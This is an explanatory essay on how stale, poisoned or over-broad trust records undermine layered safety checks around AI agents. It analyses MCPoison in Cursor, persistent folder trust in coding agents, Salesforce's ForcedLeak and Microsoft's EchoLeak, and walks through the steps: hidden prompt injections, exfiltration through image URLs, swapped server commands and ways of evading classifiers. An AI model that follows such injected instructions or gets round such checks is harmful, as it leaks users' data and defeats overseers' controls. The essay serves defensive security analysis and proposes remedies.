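# How stale or poisoned trust records defeat layered safety checks in agent pipelines

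## What a trust record is and how it can cancel several checks at once

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in steps. It reads material, plans, calls outside software to look something up or change something, and uses the result to choose its next step. Because an agent can do damage, companies put safety checks along its path. These checks take time and money, so companies also let the system store earlier verdicts, such as that a tool is approved, a web address is on the approved list, or a sender is known. A trust record is a stored verdict that something is safe or authorized, which later decisions rely on instead of judging again. If the thing has changed since then, or the record was false from the start, a harmful input can bypass checks that would otherwise have stopped it.

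An online shop might use an agent to answer customers' email. The agent reads a message, plans a reply, calls a tool that looks up orders, and sends the reply. An input detector scans each message for hidden instructions. A monitor, usually a second model, reviews each tool call before it runs. An outbound filter examines the reply's destination, links, and data. The system prompts an employee to approve or reject anything unusual, such as a refund. Here, a check means any layer that can stop a harmful input or action.

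Commercial systems have a similar structure. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes how the Gemini assistant uses classifiers to filter malicious instructions out of emails and files, redacts suspicious links, and asks for confirmation before risky operations such as deleting a calendar event. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers around Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A probe scans what the agent reads, and a classifier judges what it is about to do.

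The attack that matters most here is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an AI model reads and the model follows it as an instruction. In the shop, a customer's email might include a line in white type telling the agent to fetch other people's addresses and mail them to a stranger. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that this can work without direct input from the user, and does not expect anyone to "solve" the problem and move on. This is why there are several checks instead of one.

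The shop's agent reaches its order-lookup tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that AI agents use to find and call outside tools, each offered by an MCP server. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) divide such an exchange into three stages in *SoK*, a survey of agent security. The agent first retrieves a description of the tool, then sends a request with its parameters, and then adds the result to its working text, where it can influence the next step. An outside party therefore supplies text both before and after the call. Shi and colleagues think fixed lists of approved sources are insufficient because one MCP store alone offers more than 34,000 third-party tool endpoints.

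### Six questions to ask of a trust record

Suppose an employee of the shop, tired of prompts, clicks "always allow" for the order-lookup tool. That click writes a trust record.

| Question | The "always allow" record |
|---|---|
| What does it attach to? | The tool's name, whatever code or server stands behind the name |
| Who can write it? | Any employee who gets the prompt |
| What evidence does it rest on? | One glance at one harmless call |
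| Which checks does it skip or soften? | The human prompt, and the monitor too if the monitor ignores approved tools |
| When does it end? | When somebody remembers to delete it |
| What happens if nobody can confirm its status? | The call goes ahead |

A record's binding is what it attaches to, which can be a name, a folder path or the exact content of a file. A record bound to a name stays valid even if the thing behind the name changes. Binding to exact content is safer but far more annoying, because the record lapses at the first edit. A record also has a scope, which is the set of things, actions, users and places it covers. The shop's record might cover one employee's session or the whole company, and lookups of one order or of all orders.

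The questions about who can write a record and what it is based on concern provenance, which means where information came from and who handled it along the way. If the agent can write its own records from what it reads, anyone who sends it an email can indirectly write them too.

A trust record can weaken a check without disabling it. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped what the user wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged consent. The user had approved a similar action earlier, or had said something that sounded like permission, and the classifier wrongly treated that as covering the new action. The sample is small, but the pattern is worrying because an old approval became evidence in a new judgment.

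A trust record ends when it expires or is revoked. Its time to live (TTL) sets how long the system can use it before fetching or judging it again, and revocation withdraws trust before then. If the system can't reach whatever would confirm the record, it can fail open and proceed, or fail closed and refuse. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) give an example of failing open, in which an approval request counts as granted after two hours of silence, so an attacker who submits one on a Friday gets the action done before anyone reviews it on Monday. They compiled their threat list partly with generative AI, and the example is a scenario rather than a reported incident, but it still shows the design flaw clearly.

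### Stale, poisoned and over-broad records

A stale record was right at first but no longer matches the thing it covers. The shop's employee may have approved a good tool, and somebody later changed its settings. A web domain on an allowlist may expire and pass to a new owner, as happened at Salesforce. A poisoned record was false from the start because an attacker caused it to be written or influenced what it said. For example, an email could lead the agent to write "accounts has cleared this address for customer data" in its notes.

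Some trust records have always covered more than anyone had judged, even though nothing has changed since approval and no attacker was involved. For example, programmers who use Claude Code often write a standing rule that lets the agent run Python without asking. Because Python is a general programming language, the rule permits nearly everything, including deleting files or sending them elsewhere. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about permission to read email, which an agent can use to summarize meeting notes or to find password-reset links. They also prove, by reduction from the halting problem, that no verifier can decide in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will stay inside a fixed set of permissions. An approver therefore can't run one universal test and rely on it for any agent, though verifying a particular simple agent may still be possible.

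Stale, poisoned and overly broad trust records need different remedies. A short time-to-live (TTL) limits how long a stale record stays in use. It helps much less against poisoning if the system renews the record from the same tainted source, and it doesn't fix a rule that was too broad when it was written.

### Why systems keep them

Anthropic lets Claude Code use a fixed list of read-only tools and edit files inside the user's project without calling the classifier, partly to save time and money. Each edit would otherwise have to wait for a model, and the programmer can review the edits later through version control.

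*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also had a research vendor run coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and real programmers may well be more careful because they are guarding their own code. These caveats are less able to explain the decline over a session.

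People respond to this many prompts by writing trust records. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% whose rules for interpreters such as Python have practically the same effect.

A permission rule stays in the settings file when the system around it changes. Someone may have written it to silence a prompt that seemed to add little protection, because tired reviewers catch so little. In auto mode, permission rules take effect before the classifier, so the same rule would switch off a much stronger check. Anthropic therefore sets aside the broadest rules while auto mode is on. Narrow rules still apply, and the company concedes in its engineering account that any list of dangerous rules will be incomplete.

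### The arithmetic of layers

Engineers call stacking checks defense in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the usual argument that no single technique guarantees enough safety, so very high safety typically takes several. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". It gives a way to calculate this. If the layers fail independently, the chance that an attack passes all of them is the product of their individual miss rates.

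As an illustration, if the shop's input detector misses 10% of attacks, its monitor 20% and its outbound filter 30%, then of 100,000 attacks, 10,000 pass the detector, 2,000 of those pass the monitor, and 600 of those pass the filter. The stack therefore misses 0.6% of attacks, not counting any that the human prompt would stop.

Now let a trust record exempt 5% of the attacks from all three checks. Those 5,000 go through untouched. The other 95,000 face the full stack, which misses 570 of them. The total is 5,570, or 5.57%, about nine times the original rate. In general, with an exempt share *e* and a stack that misses a share *m*,

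total miss rate = *e* + (1 − *e*) × *m*.

Most of the damage comes from cancelling the checks together. If the record had exempted the same 5,000 attacks from the input detector alone, the monitor and the filter would still have stopped all but 300 of them, and the overall miss rate would have been 0.87% instead of 5.57%. Halving every layer's miss rate would reduce the overall rate eightfold, to 0.075%, if there were no exemption, but with the exemption in place it would only fall from 5.57% to 5.07%.

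The 5% figure is also optimistic, because it is based on attackers who are covered by the trust record only by accident. An attacker who knows that mail from a certain supplier skips the checks will try to send from that supplier's account. The miss rate is 50.3% if half of all attacks come that way, and 100% if all of them do.

Assuming that the layers fail independently is also generous. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for safeguarding generative AI, calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact", because layers that share training data, base models or infrastructure fail together. Its formal result assumes an event with probability at most γ that degrades all the layers at once. Adding layers can't bring the certifiable joint miss rate below γ, so the designer has to reduce γ itself to lower that floor. A trust record that several checks consult is a common cause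 of this kind, even if the checks share nothing else.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how far real checks depart from independent failure, using 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of these actions would together have missed 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%. Pairing judges from different vendors made their errors only slightly more independent. When one of the judges was instead combined with a layer of fixed text-matching rules, the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% predicted for independent errors. However, no attacker was adapting to the checks, and there was too little data to establish independence. On a set of cloud-computing cases outside the rule layer's usual domain, that layer alone missed 52.9%. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) says it is still an open question whether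 the layers around agents fail independently enough to give real assurance.

Correlated failure also lowers the ninefold figure. In Yang's measurements, 5.2% of attacks got past two judges. Adding the same 5% exemption raises the total to about 9.9%, not quite double. The trust record lets through nearly five extra attacks in every hundred in both cases, but the relative increase is largest for the stack that otherwise misses the fewest.

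### Complete mediation

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for computers that many people share. One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder add that designers should be skeptical of any proposal to gain speed by remembering the result of such a check, and that the system must update remembered results when someone's authority changes.

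They offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and their paper contains a design that relaxes this one. An access control list names the people who may use an object. Consulting the list at every memory reference would be slow, so the design copies the permission into a fast "shadow" register at first use and checks the copy afterwards. Changes to the list do not affect copies already loaded, so if an owner removes a user from the list, that user's running program keeps its access. To restore full revocation, the system would have to clear every shadow register, so that the next use forces a new check.

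Security engineers now call this weakness a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, the period between checking something and using it, when it can change. Commit-time authorization, a recent design for agents, narrows the gap by checking authority again when the agent acts. In the shop, the gap opens when the employee clicks "always allow" and stays open until somebody deletes the record.

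## Coding agents that remember an approval after the approved thing has changed

Until July 2025, the code editor Cursor had the same weakness as the shop's "always allow" button. Cursor contains an AI agent that can edit files and run commands, and a programming project can supply MCP servers for the agent to use. A settings file in the project lists each server's name, the command that starts it on the programmer's machine, and any arguments for that command. Cursor asked the user to approve each new entry, but it stored the approval under the entry's name and never checked whether the command had later changed.

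Programmers usually share a project through a repository, a store of files that each contributor can change. *CVE-2025-54136*, by Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) of the security firm Check Point, showed how a contributor could exploit this through a flaw they called MCPoison. An attacker with write access adds an MCP server entry with a harmless command. A colleague opens the project and approves the entry when prompted. The attacker then replaces the command but keeps the name. The next time the colleague fetches the latest files or reopens the project, Cursor recognizes the name and runs the new command without a prompt. Cursor starts these servers every time the project opens, so the attack repeats until somebody notices. The command runs with the colleague's own privileges, on a machine that may well hold source code and cloud passwords.

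MCPoison doesn't need prompt injection, because Cursor starts the server without going through the language model. An input detector would therefore have nothing to catch, and there would be no tool call for a monitor to flag. The only check that could have stopped the attack was the prompt asking the user for approval, and Cursor didn't show it again because the user had approved the server before it was changed.

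Charikov and colleagues reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, released on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, so the researchers tested the new version themselves. Cursor now ties approval to an entry's content instead of its name, so any change to the entry, even an added space, brings the prompt back.

### Three vendors that don't call it a flaw

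*Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the security company Mindgard, describes similar behavior in three terminal-based coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Mindgard reported it to all three vendors in February 2026. When a user first opens a project, these agents ask whether the user trusts the folder, which is a broader question than Cursor asked. If the user says yes, they load the project's settings and keep loading them in later sessions, even if the settings have changed.

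Those settings can list MCP servers to start. They can also define hooks, commands that the agent runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. Mindgard counted nine further routes in Claude Code through which a changed file could take effect without a new approval. In Codex, a project's settings can also affect the sandbox, which limits what the agent's commands can access, and the rules for when Codex has to ask the user. One stale record can therefore weaken several other checks.

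Claude Code uses a second prompt to get approval for each MCP server that a project lists. The prompt showed the user the server's command and arguments, but Belt found in *MCP Config Swap* that Claude Code saved only the server's name after the user approved it. Belt confirmed this on two versions from early 2026. Cursor had stopped tying approvals to the name alone the previous summer.

The vendors agreed that their products behave this way but did not consider it a vulnerability. Anthropic closed Mindgard's report as "Informative", OpenAI as "Informational / P5", and Google as "Won't Fix – Intended Behavior". Anthropic does fix flaws that take effect before the user trusts a project. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes two that Anthropic patched in Claude Code. One let a project's code run before the user had accepted the trust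 dialog, and the other could leak the user's Anthropic keys before then. So Anthropic treats the user's decision to trust a project as the security boundary, and considers whatever the project does afterwards to be covered by that decision.

### The case for trusting a folder once

Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) includes Anthropic's fullest statement of this position, written in reply to a later report of the same kind. Anthropic wrote that trusting a folder covers the repository's settings and any content the user later checks out into it, including other branches (parallel versions of the project). It added that Workspace Trust in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, applies the same rule.

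An attacker also needs a way to change the project's MCP file. Anthropic told Belt that somebody who can do this, for example by getting a change merged, already has significant trust within that project. This argument has some force, because the same person could alter the project's build script or tests, which the programmer will probably run soon afterward. A new approval prompt for the MCP file would leave those other routes open.

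Anthropic told Mindgard that users should rely on ordinary development practices such as code review and pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can inspect before they become part of the project. Review covers every file, including the build script. OpenAI's reviewer added that asking again after every change could cause approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because they get so many. If several programming tools each ask about the same change, the user has to approve it several times.

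### What Mindgard says in reply

Mindgard's first complaint is that someone who clicks "trust" is consenting to a particular set of files, but nothing in the dialog indicates that the approval also covers every future change by every future contributor. An approval given in January would cover changes made by a thief who steals a contributor's access token in March, or by a contractor who joins in July.

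*TrustFall*, published by the security company Adversa AI, covers projects that are hostile from the start, but it also compares the trust dialogs of four coding agents. Gemini CLI's dialog names the MCP servers that a project would start. The dialog in Cursor's terminal agent warns about MCP without listing the servers, while those in Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI ask only a general question about the folder. A more detailed dialog would make the user's first approval better informed, but it couldn't describe changes made later. Mindgard found that Gemini CLI, which has the most informative dialog of the four, still loaded later changes without asking.

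Mindgard argues that a code reviewer can easily miss one altered word in a settings file in a forty-file change, especially if they don't know that the word launches a program. Some evidence suggests that reviewers also become less strict with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, the share they approved rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The agents' code may have improved, so the shift doesn't prove that the reviewers became careless.

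Immersive Labs demonstrated an attack in which code review can't protect the reviewer, because the attacker's command runs before the review takes place. The maintainer of an open-source project trusts its folder and, months later, receives a pull request from a stranger. The maintainer switches to the stranger's branch to inspect it and opens Claude Code to help. Before the maintainer types anything, Claude Code starts a server that the branch added. The stranger has no standing in the project, which undercuts the argument that such an attacker must already be trusted. A careful maintainer would read a stranger's tests before running them, but may not realize that opening an agent can also run commands.

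Anthropic and Mindgard both correctly cite VS Code in support of their positions. Workspace Trust persists when the contents of a folder change. But according to Microsoft's documentation for MCP servers, which Mindgard quotes, users must confirm their trust again when they change a server's configuration. Microsoft lets trust in the folder last and requires a narrower approval for the part that starts programs. That seems a better interpretation of what a user means by trusting a project, since it doesn't require a new decision whenever somebody edits a paragraph of documentation.

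### How often people approve, and what they read

Approval fatigue is the vendors' best practical argument, and there are now several measurements of it. Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt, as described earlier, partly because many commands are harmless. But Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

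Smaller studies suggest why. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users of AI agents said they used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away, and only three read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent approve its own actions. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for an informed decision, for instance by showing a command that runs a script but not what the script would do.

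Knowing the danger doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approvals. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers, most of whom were very worried about leaked secrets and unsafe commands. Those who had heard of more incidents weren't more careful when approving actions. Developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving more requests without checking them closely than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. Even among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. So the vendors can't assume that developers who review code carefully also check approval requests carefully, or that doing one makes up for not doing the other.

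Mindgard responds to concerns about prompt fatigue by saying that a project's MCP settings and hooks rarely change after the first setup, so it expects most users to see no extra prompts in an ordinary week. It offers no measurements, though the claim is plausible for small settings files. A simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) lends the idea some support. When each prompt makes the next approval more likely, cutting the number of prompts reduces successful attacks only if the important prompts remain. The simulation's ranking of policies depends on how quickly people are assumed to tire.

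Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are presumably about quality rather than safety, but they show that users don't approve everything. A rare prompt that shows exactly what has changed might get more attention than the hundredth request to run a command.

Such a prompt would still be far from reliable, since most of Anthropic's paid testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. The agent's default behavior when the user pays no attention may therefore matter more than the prompt's wording. If the agent keeps a changed item disabled until somebody reviews it, a distracted user only loses the use of a tool.

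### Binding an approval to a hash

Mindgard, Belt and Immersive Labs all propose similar remedies that use a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file of any length. Changing a single character in the file produces a different hash, and with a sound method such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A program can therefore check whether a file has changed by comparing its current hash with an earlier one.

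In Mindgard's version, when the user first trusts a project, the agent hashes the settings files and any files they refer to, such as hook scripts. It stores the hashes with the trust record and computes them again at the start of each session. If any differ, the agent stops, shows the user what changed and who changed it, and asks for approval again. If the user refuses, the agent doesn't start the affected item.

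OpenAI and Google already do something like this for hooks. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex records trust against a hook's current hash and skips any new or changed hook until the user reviews it. Google's *Gemini CLI hooks* says that Gemini CLI fingerprints each project hook. If the hook's name or command changes, for example because the user fetched a colleague's update, Gemini CLI treats it as new and warns the user before running it. There seems to be little reason to give a command that starts an MCP server less protection than a command in a hook, since both run with the user's privileges.

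The protection has gaps even in Codex. In August 2026, Datadog Security Labs found that a project's MCP settings could still make Codex start a program as soon as the user trusted the folder, without the separate review that hooks get. Datadog Security Labs also notes that the hook review covers only the hook's definition, not the contents of any file the definition refers to. If a user approves a hook that runs a script, somebody could presumably rewrite the script without triggering another review.

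Anthropic's current documentation describes a separate approval prompt for the MCP servers in a project's shared file. A freshly cloned project's settings can't approve its servers until the user trusts the folder. Nobody can answer the prompt in an automated run, so Claude Code fails open and loads the servers without asking. The documentation is hard to reconcile with Immersive Labs' demonstration, in which a newly added server started without a prompt. One possible explanation is an earlier choice to approve all of the project's servers, which Belt says also covers servers added later. Anthropic's reply to Immersive Labs did not change the underlying rule. In its security documentation, Anthropic advises users to verify proposed changes to critical files themselves.

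### Seventeen flaws that vendors did fix

Vendors have accepted many related problems as vulnerabilities. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories, which are public notices about a flaw and its fix. In each case, an agent did something with lasting effects that went beyond what an approval, an allowlist entry or an operator's policy permitted. The collection excludes forged approvals and actions that ran without approval. Thirteen of the advisories are about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own machine, two are about Cursor, and two are about Claude Code. These examples of how approvals fail can't be used to estimate how often they fail.

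In five cases, including MCPoison, an approval remained in effect after something changed. In one of the others, an OpenClaw user approved a command that ran a script, somebody rewrote the script, and the old approval covered the new contents. In another, an operator tightened the policy while an approved action was waiting in a queue, and OpenClaw carried out the action anyway. The last two involved a changed search path (the list of folders where a computer looks for a program by name) and a redirected symbolic link (a file that points to another location).

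In the other 12 cases, the approval had never covered what the agent did, and nothing had changed between approval and action. When an OpenClaw user chose "Allow Always" for one exact command, the record also permitted the same program with different arguments. An approval to transfer a file on one machine also worked on another. Claude Code could load the latest version of a plugin from a branch instead of the fixed version the user had approved, if the branch's name matched that version's identifier. These cases are closer to the overly broad records described earlier than to stale ones.

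How many of the 17 a stored hash would have caught depends on what the hash covers and when the agent compares it.

| What differed from the approval | Cases | Would a stored hash have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| The settings: Cursor's edited command, and hooks from another folder in Claude Code | 2 | Yes, if it covered the settings |
| The contents of a script that the approved command runs | 1 | Only if it also covered the script |
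| The search path, a symbolic link or the operator's policy | 3 | No, because the approved text stayed the same |
| Arguments that the prompt hid from the user | 2 | No, because the hash would match the hidden arguments too |
| The program, arguments, folder, environment, machine or version in the request that ran | 9 | Only if it covered the whole request and the agent compared it at the moment of running |

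Hashing settings files would have caught two cases, or three if the hash also covered scripts. The sorting involves some judgment. The Claude Code case with another folder's hooks counts as caught only because two folders' hooks would normally differ. Hashing the complete request and comparing the hash just before the action would raise the total to 12. This design is considerably more demanding than Mindgard's check at the start of a session, and it would prompt users more often because an approval for one set of arguments would no longer cover a different set.

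The five remaining cases needed other fixes. OpenClaw now checks that a program's name still leads to the approved program, refuses a working folder that is a symbolic link, and checks the current policy when it delivers a queued action. The last fix leaves a small gap, as Santos-Grueiro points out, because the action runs slightly later on another machine. Cursor and OpenClaw addressed the hidden arguments by changing what their prompts display. A hash would have done harm there, because it would have preserved an approval that the user never knowingly gave.

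Some changes happen entirely outside the project. Belt gives the example of an entry that downloads a software package by name and runs it. If an attacker publishes a malicious new version of the package, the entry and its hash stay the same. They also stay the same when the operator of a remote tool changes it. Naming an exact package version would help in Belt's example, but each update would then need a new approval. Immersive Labs concedes that an attacker with access to the machine could also alter the stored hashes, and that some users will click straight through the new prompt.

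### What agent frameworks check when an approved call runs

Many companies build agents on a framework, a ready-made library that handles tool calls and approvals. Most of the 17 cases depended on whether the software compared the approval with the action when it ran the action, so the way a framework handles this check affects everything built on it. Santos-Grueiro examined several of these frameworks.

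LangChain, a popular framework, can pause a tool call until a person decides on it. In the version tested, it matches decisions to waiting calls by their position in the list. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, runs every waiting action once the user confirms. Neither rechecks the approval policy or the state of the outside world when the tool runs. LangGraph, a related framework for multi-step agents, also stores approvals with no expiry and no way to withdraw them.

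Before running a tool, OpenAI's Agents SDK looks up a decision tied to that particular call and to a fingerprint of its arguments, so an approval for one set of arguments won't match another. According to its documentation, Claude Code rechecks where a file path leads when it opens the file, which helps against a redirected symbolic link. Each of these checks covers one kind of mismatch on one route. A fingerprint of the arguments, for example, doesn't change when somebody rewrites the file they name.

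Suppose the online shop builds its agent on LangChain, and the agent asks to refund an order. An employee approves the refund at noon, but a colleague refunded the same customer by phone a minute earlier. The request hasn't changed since the employee approved it, so its hash would still match. Unless the shop's refund tool checks the order again, the customer gets the money twice. Santos-Grueiro's commit-time authorization puts the final check in the service that makes the change, because that service can read the order's current state.

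## An expired domain on Salesforce's allowlist

A web address can change owners without anyone editing a file, so the hash checks that Mindgard proposes for settings files wouldn't detect the change. In September 2025 the security company Noma showed how such a change could expose customer data in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. Companies use Salesforce's customer relationship management (CRM) systems to store their contacts, sales and correspondence. Noma named the attack ForcedLeak and rated it 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual scale for the severity of software flaws.

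The attack begins with Web-to-Lead, a feature that saves enquiries from a form on a company's public website as "leads" in the CRM. *ForcedLeak* (2025), Noma's own disclosure, reports that the form's name, company and email fields hold at most 80 characters each, while the description field holds 42,000. The attacker hides instructions in the description field and submits the form. Later, an employee asks the agent to look at this lead, answer the person's questions and draft a reply. The agent reads the description and follows the attacker's instructions along with the employee's. It looks up the email addresses of the company's leads and ends its answer with an image whose web address contains them.

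To display an image, a browser has to request it from the server named in the image's URL. The request includes the rest of the URL, which servers commonly log. Whoever runs the server can then read the customers' email addresses in the log, while the employee sees at most a broken image.

Salesforce guarded against this with a content security policy, a set of rules that a website sends with its pages to list where the browser may load images, scripts and other material from. The browser blocks images from anywhere else. Salesforce's image list had 22 domain entries, and one covered my-salesforce-cms.com, whose registration had lapsed. Noma bought the domain for $5, ran a server behind it and received the data.

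### Which layers failed for other reasons

The expired domain is only one of the four weaknesses Noma lists. Salesforce did too little to clean the text that strangers typed into the form, and the agent was vulnerable to prompt injection. The agent also had more freedom than its task required. It answered "Orange" when Noma asked what color red and yellow make, so it wasn't confined to sales work. More seriously, it could read every lead's email address when asked about just one lead. The last weakness Noma lists is that employees' requests are predictable, but that is hardly a fault, since companies buy the agent so that employees can ask it about leads.

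The other layers would have missed the attack even if Salesforce had renewed the domain. The stale entry removed only the browser's check on where the image came from, but because the other layers had already failed, losing that check was enough to let the data out.

In *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*, Martin (2025) quotes Noma as saying that the theft "would have been impossible" without a way around the content security policy. That is true of the attack Noma carried out, but the expired domain may not have been the only way around. The same list allowed images from any address under amazonaws.com, where anyone with an Amazon cloud account can rent servers and storage. An attacker could presumably have sent the image request to a rented Amazon address instead of paying $5 for the expired domain. The amazonaws.com entry was too broad from the day Salesforce wrote it, rather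 than stale.

Data could also leave by routes that no image allowlist covers. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a later attack, again through a public Agentforce lead form, in which the agent sent out the lead data by email. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) credits Capsule Security with the discovery. Salesforce patched this flaw too, but it shows that the agent could still treat a stranger's text as instructions months after Salesforce had dealt with the expired domain.

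### What an entry for a domain asserts

Companies rent domain names, usually by the year, through firms called registrars. If the holder stops paying, the name eventually goes back on sale, and the next buyer controls every website and subdomain under it. Salesforce's allowlist entry was a wildcard, so it covered any subdomain the buyer might create.

Whoever added my-salesforce-cms.com to the list presumably meant to allow images from Salesforce's own content system. The browser can only check whether the domain name in an image's address matches an entry, and a content security policy doesn't record who held the domain when it was approved. An entry therefore stays trusted until somebody removes it, even if the domain changes hands. Salesforce's *CspTrustedSite* describes a similar limitation in the records where customers keep their own approved addresses. Each record has an address, a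 description, an on-off switch, and settings for the pages and types of content it covers, but no field for an owner, a review date or an expiry date.

An encrypted connection doesn't reveal a new owner either. A basic web certificate confirms that a server's operator controls the domain, and the new owner does control it. The previous owner's certificate may also remain valid after the sale.

Registration data offers a better test, because anyone can look up when a domain was registered and when its registration expires. Salesforce could run a daily script that compares this data with the allowlist. The script should raise an alarm if a listed domain no longer exists, is about to expire, or has a creation date later than its allowlist entry. A later creation date strongly suggests that the name lapsed and somebody registered it again. The script should query the registry, because domain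 name caches can keep returning results for a name after the registry has withdrawn it.

Some changes of owner would still go undetected. A private sale can leave the creation date unchanged, and registrars often hide the holder's identity. A new registrar or new name servers (the machines that direct traffic for a domain) may indicate a sale, but companies also change these routinely. For domains it owns, a company has a simpler remedy. It can renew them automatically and remove a domain from the allowlist before giving it up.

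An expiry date on the allowlist entry would have helped only if it had fallen before an attacker bought the domain and the person renewing the entry had checked who owned the domain. Noma doesn't say when the registration lapsed, so we can't tell how soon the entry would have had to expire. Suspending a doubtful entry until somebody reviews it does little harm, since the worst result is usually a missing picture.

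### Salesforce's fix is another allowlist

Noma reported ForcedLeak on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later. In August, according to Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, the company began requiring human confirmation for ten standard agent actions, such as canceling an order or resetting a password. The advisories cite prompt injection in general and don't mention ForcedLeak. Displaying an image wasn't one of the ten actions, so the new confirmation requirement wouldn't have interrupted Noma's attack.

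Salesforce also took back the expired domain, and on 8 September it began enforcing a list of "Trusted URLs" for everything its agents produce. Noma published its findings on 25 September. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that the Salesforce web app replaces any address that isn't on the list with a placeholder before the browser displays the agent's answer. This stops both links that an employee might click and images that load automatically. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce called the enforcement "a crucial defense-in-depth control".

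The new URL filter isn't fully independent of the older content security policy. Salesforce's *Manage Trusted URLs* explains that customers' entries also go into the policy, so a bad entry can weaken both checks. Salesforce also adds its own addresses to the policy, and these don't appear in the customer's list. The expired domain was probably one of them, in which case a customer's administrator couldn't have found it by reviewing that list. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that the enforcement allows standard Salesforce addresses by default. If my-salesforce-cms.com had remained among those defaults, the new filter would presumably have let Noma's image through, just as the browser did. Salesforce fixed that vulnerability by taking back the domain, and the filter mainly addressed others.

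Customers now have to maintain their part of the list. An agent's link to an outside feedback form or help page stops working until an administrator approves the domain. Blocking by default is safer, but it gives administrators a reason to add entries quickly and broadly. Salesforce permits wildcards, and according to TechNadu, each entry applies across the customer's whole Salesforce system, not just to its agents. Only staff with two powerful permissions can edit the list, which at least limits who can add a bad entry.

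When an administrator adds an address, Salesforce's form has image loading switched on by default, which makes new entries broader than many administrators probably intend. Someone who only wants the agent to link to a feedback form also lets pages load images from that site unless they turn the setting off. PromptArmor advises administrators to turn it off and to avoid wildcards for sites where the public can post content.

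### EchoLeak and a service that was still genuine

Three months before ForcedLeak became public, Aim Security's research arm, Aim Labs, disclosed a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot searches an employee's mail, files and chats for text relevant to a question and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how an outsider could steal that material by sending one email.

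The email was long and had sections on many workplace topics, so Copilot was likely to retrieve part of it whatever the employee asked about. Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection missed it because the email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. The instructions were meant to make Copilot put the most sensitive information it could see into the address of an image. Copilot normally removed outside links and images from its answers, but its filter didn't catch a less common way of writing them. Neither the classifier nor the filter failed because of a trust record.

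Microsoft's content security policy still blocked the image, because the attacker's server wasn't on its list of allowed image sources. The list did include every address under teams.microsoft.com, where Microsoft's chat program Teams ran a service that fetched content from outside addresses. The attacker therefore used that service's address for the image and included in it the stolen data and the address of their own server. The browser contacted Microsoft, as the policy allowed, and Microsoft's server passed the request on to the attacker. Ravia had first found a similar function in Microsoft's SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation, while the Teams route required only that the victim ask Copilot an ordinary question.

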